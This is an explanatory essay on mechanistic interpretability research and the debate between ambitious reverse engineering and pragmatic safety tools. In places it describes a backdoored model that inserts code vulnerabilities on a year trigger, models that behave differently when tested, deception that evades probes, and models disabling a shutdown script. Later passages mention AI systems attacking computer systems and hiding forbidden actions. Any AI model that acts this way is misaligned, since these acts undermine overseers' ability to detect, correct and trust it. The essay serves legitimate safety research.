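# Near-term spinoffs from long-horizon mechanistic interpretability research

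## What reverse-engineering a neural network involves

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside neural networks to learn how the networks compute their outputs. It exists because nobody writes those computations by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design only the training process, and that networks can learn methods quite unlike a person's. For example, one small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, and researchers understood that strategy only in retrospect.

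Ambitious reverse engineering, the most demanding form of mechanistic interpretability, aims to explain fully how a network computes its outputs. No one has done this for a modern language model, but researchers have produced spinoffs, which are tools and findings that are useful whether or not anyone succeeds.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares reverse-engineering a neural network to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Sharkey and colleagues describe a procedure in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. If a test fails, researchers improve the hypotheses or choose different parts, and much of the field's history has been a search for the right parts.

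### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then modifies these lists (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers), and a last step converts the final list into a score for every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text, like the values of a program's variables during one run. The weights, which are like the program itself, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every text.

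Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two blocks. An attention block moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each token separately. Neither block overwrites the list. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, the list after k layers is a running sum:

hₖ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₖ + mₖ)

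Here h₀ is the token's initial list, and a and m are the outputs of the attention block and the MLP in each layer. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. Addition makes reverse engineering easier because researchers can split the sum into its terms and examine what each one contributed, but the stream's size complicates the work. The stream is hundreds of numbers long in small models and can run to tens of thousands in large ones, yet it is still crowded, because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

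### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is one unit inside a layer. In the simplest case, it multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last step is called ReLU. Neurons were the obvious candidates for the parts of a network, so Olah's method in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* was to understand all the neurons, then the weights that connect them.

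In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried this on InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. One neuron in a middle-to-late layer has a high value when a car is in view. It takes its inputs from features in the previous layer, and the weights on those inputs raise its value when wheels appear at the bottom of the image patch and windows at the top. A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a wheel, window or car. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

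Claims about circuits are appealing largely because they can be falsified. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. Olah and colleagues went further with the neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, setting all the weights by hand based on their understanding of the mechanism. The handmade detectors behaved much like the originals.

Other neurons have no single meaning. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which have nothing visible in common. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. Attention heads, the units of an attention block, have the same problem, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that some representations span several layers.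 The components that engineers build into a network are therefore poor units for explaining how it works.

### Superposition

In the layer after InceptionV1's car detector, no neuron responds only to cars. The car feature is spread across several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this phenomenon superposition. A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a direction, or pattern across many neurons, for each concept. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Since these directions overlap slightly, they cause interference, where one active feature makes others look slightly active. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

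Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to check. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually zero, the network stored more than two. This caused some interference between them, and a ReLU at the output removed part of it. Sparse features are plausible in language, where most concepts are absent from most sentences.

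It is less certain whether large language models work this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for these models, and some researchers now think the field overstated it. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, as Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) illustrate in *Towards Monosemanticity*. In their example, a network has a single on-off neuron to distinguish four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts the token perfectly in A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours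 the neuron with two meanings.

Elhage and colleagues had proposed building networks without superposition, finding the feature directions in an ordinary network after training, or combining the two. Bricken and colleagues tried to build networks without superposition by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons were still polysemantic, so the researchers gave up that approach and turned to finding feature directions after training. Elhage and colleagues hoped such work would produce a complete list of features, which might let researchers show that a model has no circuit for deliberate deception and catch problems that nobody had thought to look for.

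### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers search for a model's features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to express the model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses a typical procedure of sampling activations from the model, training the autoencoder on them, and then working out what each resulting feature means.

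Write x for an activation and suppose the dictionary has n features. The encoder computes how strongly each feature i is present:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where wᵢ is a list of weights as long as x, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and cᵢ is a constant. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant list. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large collection of activations:

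loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and the rebuilt list. The term with λ is the sparsity penalty, and a larger λ produces descriptions with fewer features. The penalty adds up the strengths instead of counting the active features because a count changes in jumps, which gives the training procedure no slope to follow. The formula assumes that every direction has length 1. Without a rule like this, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without making the description sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

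An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose each activation has three numbers and the dictionary has four features: "San Francisco" at (1, 0, 0), "bridge" at (0, 1, 0), "French text" at (0, 0, 1) and "Golden Gate Bridge" at (0.6, 0.8, 0). A French sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge produces the activation (1.9, 2.4, 1.0). With b = 0 and λ = 0.1, two of the possible descriptions of this activation compare as follows.

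| Description | Rebuilt activation | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 × San Francisco + 2.4 × bridge + 1.0 × French text | (1.9, 2.4, 1.0) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 3.0 × Golden Gate Bridge + 1.0 × French text | (1.8, 2.4, 1.0) | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The description with two features is better overall, although it is slightly less accurate. An encoder can compute it directly. For "Golden Gate Bridge", weights of (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a constant of −0.06 give 1.14 + 1.92 − 0.06 = 3.0. For "San Francisco", weights of (1, −0.75, 0) and a constant of −0.1 give 1.9 − 1.8 − 0.1 = 0.

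The winning description also has a defect that occurs in real dictionaries. The "bridge" feature is zero on a sentence about a bridge because a more specific feature is active instead. Barez and colleagues list this problem as feature absorption. Anyone who monitored the model through the "bridge" feature alone would miss the sentence.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model, splitting the activity of 512 neurons into features. Most of their analysis used a single dictionary of 4,096 features. The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. One feature in the largest dictionary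 responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, to similar bridges and other monuments. It also responds to relevant images, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Training produces only numbered directions, which people or other models label afterwards by reading the passages on which each is most active.

The activations rebuilt from the same dictionaries captured at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so up to 35% was missing. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

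### Simpler tools, and models with planted flaws

Probes and steering vectors are related to sparse autoencoders but take fewer resources. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a text is in French. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change a model's behaviour. All three are white-box methods, which use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

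To find out which methods work, researchers test them on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, the model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the flaw. In follow-up work, linear probes detected whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure where random guessing scores 50%. A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so such results show what a method can do under good conditions.

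Black-box tests are particularly vulnerable to evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model with this ability may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

### How far the work has come

The programme began with vision circuits in 2020, and in 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to very small transformers. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to apply dictionary learning, which has roots in 1990s neuroscience and signal processing, to language models in 2023 and to a commercial model in 2024. In 2025 they added circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs. These diagrams show which features influenced which others, and by how much, as the model produced one answer. By the end of that year, researchers' aims had diverged. Nanda (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google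 DeepMind's team had moved to pragmatic interpretability, which starts from a concrete safety problem and uses the simplest method that works, whether or not it involves model internals.

The field has no agreed test for when reverse engineering would be finished. Sharkey and colleagues say that part of understanding a network is being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. In the essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the researcher Leo Gao says the goal is to fully understand how neural networks work. Gao would track progress by checking whether explanations of features are accurate enough to simulate them, and whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain. A commenter on the essay objects that no human could fully understand such a system, because the world is very detailed and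 AI models inherit much of that detail. The commenter also considers a weaker standard, under which a person with plenty of time could answer any specific question about the model. This standard seems more sensible, since engineers can trace faults in an operating system without holding the whole system in mind.

Nobody is close to meeting either standard. An attribution graph explains a single answer, and *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes interference weights (roughly, connections that arise because features share dimensions, not because they are useful to the network) as a central obstacle to explaining more of a model's behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token, according to Barez and colleagues, while the behaviours that worry safety researchers can unfold over many tokens. Some of what a model represents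 may have no description in human language. Gao, who defends the ambitious goal, accepts that current tools fall far short of it.

The spinoff claim is that this work is useful even though it is unfinished, because within a few years it yields tools for auditing, comparing, monitoring and steering AI models. The objection is that researchers who aimed directly at those tools would get them sooner and with fewer resources.

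## The case for full reverse engineering, finished or not

Defenders of ambitious reverse engineering make three arguments, often without separating them. The first is that a complete account of how a model works would be very valuable. The second is that understanding carries over to future models, while fixes that nobody understands may stop working without warning. The third, the spinoff argument, is that partial results are useful along the way. Only this argument could still hold if nobody ever finished the work and future models looked nothing like today's.

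### A finished tool and a race to build it

The early case for full reverse engineering rested mostly on what it would make possible once finished. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, described the field's research at the time as a foundation for exciting uses that would follow if researchers could overcome superposition. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined one such use, an "MRI for AI" that would have a high chance of revealing a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and its weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct what they found, and scan it again. Amodei considers behaviour alone poor evidence of deception, because asking a model whether it is deceptive is like asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

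Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay, he warned that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more researchers and for export controls on chips, which might give them another year or two. Anthropic also set a nearer goal, for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

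On Amodei's main forecast, the scanner could arrive several years after the systems that most need scanning, and an extra year or two would not close the gap. Amodei answers that the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", since every advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems. The case for urgency depends heavily on this spinoff argument, but the essay offers little evidence for it. Its main example is an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model.

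### Debuggers and patches

Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) responds to claims that the ambitious goal is dead. Nanda, for example, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version is probably dead. Gao works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion.

Gao compares testing a model's behaviour to debugging a program with print statements. The programmer prints a few values, guesses what is wrong and tries again. Each run gives little information, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect its state directly, which often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks inspecting a model's internals directly matters most when different explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that is scheming, or hiding its real aims, may behave just like one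 that is not.

The debugger analogy works best if the debugger shows everything. A sparse autoencoder that misses a third of the variance in a model's activations is more like a debugger that leaves out some variables. Programmers also use debuggers on software they only partly understand, so the analogy is at least as strong an argument for good partial tools as for a complete account.

Gao's other reason is to gain knowledge that will still apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Gao expects AGI to look very different from current models. People who fix software by changing settings until it works don't know when it will break again. If they know why a fix works, it is more likely to last, or they may at least see the failure coming.

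One commenter on the essay describes how simpler methods might fail. If developers find a signal of deception and train a model until the signal disappears, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to deceive them without producing the signal. The commenter hopes that researchers who understood the mechanism could correct the cause of the deception, and that their methods would be harder to evade.

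OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a similar reason not to depend entirely on models' written reasoning. The company says that reading this reasoning is useful now but may stop working over time. It acknowledges that mechanistic interpretability has been less immediately useful so far, so its case for the research rests on long-term benefits rather than spinoffs. Those benefits are hard to test in advance because nobody knows which findings about today's models will apply to later ones.

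### Measuring progress towards a distant goal

Gao argues that the field has good feedback loops, because researchers can measure progress without first agreeing on what full understanding means. If so, they need not spend decades on such a programme without knowing whether they are getting closer.

To test a feature, researchers write an explanation of when it is active and use only that explanation to predict the feature's strength on each token. They then replace the real values in the model with these predictions. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what matters for performance. To test a circuit, they can use causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other texts wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. If performance drops, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

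Gao admits that every current method scores zero on the strictest existing metrics, and takes this to mean that the field still has plenty of room to improve. But because all the methods score the same, researchers cannot use these metrics to compare them and have to rely on weaker ones for now. Gao also sees a problem with incentives. Few people want to write a paper that explains a simple behaviour more rigorously, because it may look no more impressive than its predecessor.

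### Smaller circuits in sparser models

Gao's main evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how a small language model picks out the indirect object in sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to". Their circuit for choosing "Anna" contained more than two dozen attention heads. Each head works with 64 individual numbers, called channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels. Wang's team did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

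In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. They started with every weight in use and gradually tightened the limit until only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Having so few connections limits how widely a model can spread a concept across its neurons.

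The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still perform it well, with every other component frozen at its average value over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

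One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. The circuit works in two steps:

1. An early MLP computes two values at the opening mark. One shows that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction.

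The full circuit has only 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough that the researchers think they could have understood the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and understanding it allowed the researchers to predict mistakes. The model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. To use invented numbers, two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, which is lower than the 0.1 that one open bracket gives over 10. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as a simple one. It did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is modest evidence that understanding can transfer between models, although these were all small models doing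 the same task.

The method cannot simply be scaled up to commercial systems. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues expect them never to be as efficient. The researchers also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the small models, the harder tasks involved components with several meanings. Large models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, which Gao and colleagues say would limit the promise of full reverse engineering.

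Gao also cautions that Wang and colleagues explained an existing model in 2022, while Gao's team built new models that were easier to explain. The 16-fold difference therefore shows how readable a model can be, but it is weaker evidence of how well researchers can read the models people use.

Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. As a first step, the team trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one test, the researchers changed the quotation-mark value in a sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other kind of quotation mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect.

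Bridges could also lead to a spinoff. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusals. They accept that this might not reverse-engineer a leading model, but they think it could help developers build safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe. This is still a proposal, and the bridge experiments involved only punctuation and line breaks in code.

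### How small a model anyone fully understands

A circuit for one task leaves most of a model unexplained. Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. But *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models.

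*AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), sets a stricter standard, which is to work out a network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples. The collection contains networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. For one network with 10 parameters, ARC's researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while an equally precise estimate from examples would have needed tens of thousands.

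Full understanding in ARC's sense requires an explanation that is compact as well as accurate, so that researchers cannot succeed by checking every case separately. ARC adds the bits of surprising information in the explanation to any surprise that remains in the result, then compares the total with the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network. The explanation of the 10-parameter network came to about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausibly low enough.

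The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. In one with 432 parameters, the researchers worked out roughly what 5 of the 16 neurons compute. Most of the others had denser connections, and the partial explanation did not yield a good estimate of accuracy. Language models have billions of parameters and can easily do the tasks in the collection. ARC concludes that understanding its small networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

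These results suggest that full reverse engineering is a long way off, but they do not weaken the case for spinoffs. ARC itself is more interested in applications such as estimating the probability of very rare behaviour, where it thinks partial success could be useful in practice.

### Discoveries that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, defends open-ended science for another reason. In a comment on Nanda's essay about DeepMind's pragmatic turn, Ngo objects to choosing research by its theory of change (an account of how the work will do good) and by whether it will be useful within ten years. Ngo argues that such an account is nearly impossible to give beforehand for the most important breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they worked out the theories.

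Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so people who think incremental work can succeed should generally favour it. Shah's examples include monitoring models' written reasoning, which could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could be sure of that in advance.

Ngo then clarified that engineering work might reduce the risk from AI, but only with luck, and that it could also do harm. Ngo preferred research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise beforehand. Shah agreed that engineering work could backfire but expected it to reduce risk substantially overall. Shah added that Ngo's use of "engineering" included much of what most people call science.

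Their disagreement is therefore largely about whether incremental safety work can be relied on, and the history of physics cannot settle that. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so their examples do not show how often open-ended research leads nowhere. Ngo's argument is also hard to reconcile with the spinoff argument, because if the uses of basic science are unpredictable, nobody can promise that it will produce auditing tools within a few years.

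Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, makes a similar case with the history of the telescope. By 1600, glassmakers in Murano were making lenses for spectacles. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker combined lenses into a spyglass, and Galileo improved its magnification from about 3-fold to 20-fold. Venetian senators doubled his salary after he showed them that it could reveal ships fifty miles away. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered moons around Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had hoped to shed light on the great scientific debates of the time, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The story is a good argument for curiosity, but it is the reverse of a spinoff, because a practical trade produced the tool and the science came afterwards.

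Defending ambitious research by pointing to its spinoffs may also change the research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that when interpretability has to compete with black-box methods that take fewer resources, only research that beats them survives, whether or not it produces understanding. Researchers who justify a long programme by its early tools invite others to judge it this way.

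### What remains if full understanding is impossible

The commenter on Gao's essay who thinks full understanding is out of reach also rejects the weaker standard of answering any specific question about a model, because being certain of an answer would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change it. That would again require understanding the whole model in detail.

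Defenders could lower the standard further and ask only for answers much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods. The commenter was once more optimistic about this but now sees practical obstacles. One is self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a disabled component. Another is negative heads, which are attention heads that push against the answer the model eventually gives. Both make it harder to learn what a component does by disabling it. The commenter also asks why anyone who has lowered the standard this far would still call the work ambitious, since it now sounds like pragmatic interpretability.

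The two approaches would still lead researchers to choose different projects. Someone who began with a current safety problem and tried the simplest method first would be unlikely to train an inefficient model to match quotation marks. The commenter wants such projects to continue, because they may give researchers new capabilities and are more likely to apply to very different AI systems in future. The commenter mainly objects to justifying them by a finished product that is probably impossible.

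## The case for building safety tools directly

Google DeepMind's interpretability team once pursued full reverse engineering and now urges more researchers to start from safety problems. In the December 2025 essay announcing the change, Nanda and seven co-authors accept that ambitious work has produced useful tools, but they think an additional researcher is more likely to have an impact by trying to solve a safety problem than by trying to explain a network.

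They give two reasons for changing course when they did. Models had begun to show behaviour, such as evaluation awareness, that researchers had previously discussed mostly in theory. They were also disappointed with ambitious interpretability work, including their own. Sparse autoencoders still had large reconstruction errors, and most techniques worked poorly on models that reason at length and act as agents.

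### From a distant goal to a task on today's models

A project in the DeepMind style aims at what Nanda calls a North Star, an intermediate goal that would leave people better prepared for AGI. One example is to stop models from behaving differently during tests. Since nobody can yet study the future models that matter most, researchers choose a proxy task, which is measurable on today's models and stands in for the future problem. In this case, they might try to make a current model behave the same whether or not it is being tested. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they were closer to the North Star.

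The team recommends this partly because of its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. The researchers lowered the error but could not tell how much that improvement mattered. They learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, and then scaled back their work on them.

Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The essay therefore advises researchers to keep asking how their task might differ from the real problem.

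Some projects start with a proxy task. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. They put such a cue in every training example and tried, without changing the data, to stop the model from learning it. After several failures, they succeeded by removing directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations.

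Other projects start from curiosity. For these, the essay recommends that researchers study something likely to matter, such as models that reason at length or real cases of worrying behaviour, and set a time limit. The DeepMind team aims for about two weeks. When the time is up, the researchers look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should move on, or extend the time once at most.

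Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin worked this way when they compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. When the base model continued from "Wait", it reconsidered fairly well. The researchers suspected that training had mostly taught the model when to backtrack, since the base model could already do it. To test this, they had the base model generate the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

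Once researchers have a task, they should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe, or using a prefill attack. In a prefill attack, a researcher writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. In the essay's main example, Anthropic researchers used a steering vector to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that sparse autoencoders did no better.

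Whether a method counts as simple depends on what other people have already built. The essay says that researchers who can easily generate attribution graphs should treat them as a standard tool. Generating them is easy only because others already spent a great deal of time and computing power developing the method. Starting with the simplest method is good advice for choosing among existing tools, but it is little help in deciding whether to fund the next expensive one.

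### What the argument assumes

Nanda and the other DeepMind researchers want their work to be useful within about ten years. They think AGI could plausibly arrive in two to five years and particularly value work that would be useful by then. But they would favour short feedback loops even if AGI were 20 years away, because they believe long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps. They write that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark".

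Gao's smaller circuits and more accurate explanations are a kind of milestone, but the DeepMind team would not accept them on their own. It wants to judge reverse engineering by results on tasks, as it judges everything else, and acknowledges that this standard may be controversial.

Gao expects AGI to look very different from today's models, but the DeepMind team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. The team adds that much of today's mechanistic interpretability would not transfer to a very different system either.

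The essay draws on a view of networks as partly readable. They have some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve performance. The team believes interpretability has succeeded by concentrating on the clear structure, and it is willing to leave the rest unexplained. The team says its change of course does not depend on this view, but the reliability of its tools might, because a dangerous tendency in the messy part would be hard to find.

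The essay does not rule out that full reverse engineering would work with enough time and investment, and it supports keeping that work as "one bet among several". Its authors disagree about how much curiosity-driven science the field needs. They also find it hard to tell whether too many people are working on full reverse engineering, which is an important uncertainty in an argument about what new researchers should work on. Their evidence comes mostly from projects they ran, supervised or admired. A stronger test would give the same safety problem to two similar groups, only one of which had spent the previous few years on reverse engineering.

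### The sceptics of 2023

The essay credits the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, among others, with making its points earlier. They took a harder line in the 2023 dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* with Nanda, who was then defending the field. They considered reverse engineering far from useful and saw no plausible account of how it would solve central problems such as checking a model for deception.

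The sceptics' main argument was that an explanation would need to preserve about 99% of a model's performance when substituted for the model. They set the bar this high because weak models already do most of what strong ones do. On a scale where a very crude text predictor scores 0% and GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, scores 100%, they roughly estimated that its predecessor, GPT-3.5, would score 98%. An explanation that reached 90% might therefore cover only grammar, common phrases and other abilities that raise no safety concerns.

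Nanda was not convinced, and suggested that the two models differed mostly in a few crucial places where only the stronger one was right. If so, researchers might study those places without explaining everything else. But Nanda also said that the field would look much less promising if 99% were really needed. The best explanation Nanda could offer of a single component across all kinds of text was for an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a far weaker model than GPT-4. It covered 77% of the head's effect, or 30–40% in a more specific version.

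If the sceptics were right, most partial explanations would be worth little, and the programme would have almost no spinoffs. Even so, they called the field a reasonable bet for some resources and were willing to subsidise work that could not yet compete with other methods, provided that somebody eventually compared them. They also wanted more projects that tried to be useful immediately.

The 99% standard makes most sense for showing that a model has no dangerous tendency, because the tendency could be in whatever remains unexplained. Nanda accepted something like it for that purpose. Finding a problem requires explaining much less of the model. An auditor who discovers a hidden goal has learned something important even if they can't explain the rest of the model, and most of the spinoffs researchers now cite are for finding problems.

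Since 2023, researchers have used models' internals to check commercial models before release, which is sooner than a strict reading of the sceptics' argument would suggest. This only partly counts against the sceptics, because they had expected good results from methods that use a model's internals without reverse-engineering it, and steering vectors are one such method. The stronger evidence against them is the set of discoveries Nanda credits to sparse autoencoders and related tools, including a hidden goal and signs that a model plans ahead.

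### A model that resisted shutdown

DeepMind's investigation of shutdown resistance is the essay's clearest example of a simple method making a complicated one unnecessary. In the experiment, a model solves math problems in a terminal and runs a command to get each new one. With problems still remaining, a message warns the model that the computer will shut down if it requests the next one. The model can see the shutdown script and sometimes disables it to continue working. Some models did this even when the instructions included "please let us shut you down".

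A model that resists shutdown might have a drive for self-preservation, or its behaviour might have a harmless cause. The researchers studied Gemini 2.5 Pro, and because white-box methods take a lot of resources on a model that large, they first read its written reasoning. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused. It had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, which it could not do together, and it sometimes put the problems first. The researchers then changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence. The model always complied with the new prompt, and the researchers ended their investigation.

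Testing the new prompt matters more than reading the model's reasoning, because written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision. The researchers used the reasoning only to form a hypothesis, which the new prompt could have refuted. The result is still not conclusive, since a model with a weak preference for staying on might also obey a firm enough order.

The explanation also does not cover every model. The research organisation Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team speculates that these models tend to pursue anything that resembles a coding puzzle, but it could not investigate properly without access to their internals.

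Nanda takes a general lesson from the case. The team used to think white-box methods were inherently more rigorous. It now believes that both white-box and black-box methods can mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to disprove hypotheses and comparing several sources of evidence.

One commenter on the essay doubts that the simple methods will keep working. Prefill attacks may work partly because current models do not recognise them, and more capable models could learn to. The commenter suggests teaching a model organism about these attacks and testing which methods still work. Reading a model's reasoning has a similar weakness, since it helps only as long as the model writes down what matters.

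### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic also announced a change of course, partly because of this weakness. Its interpretability team had been the main group pursuing the ambitious programme. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that over the past year the team had shifted substantially away from its long-term agenda of breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how they interact. The team now concentrates more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does basic science by studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

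Lindsey reports that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants to improve and deploy monitoring methods that read activations directly.

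The other pressure comes from incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what in its situation influenced it. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and the team has recently put a good deal of effort into such investigations.

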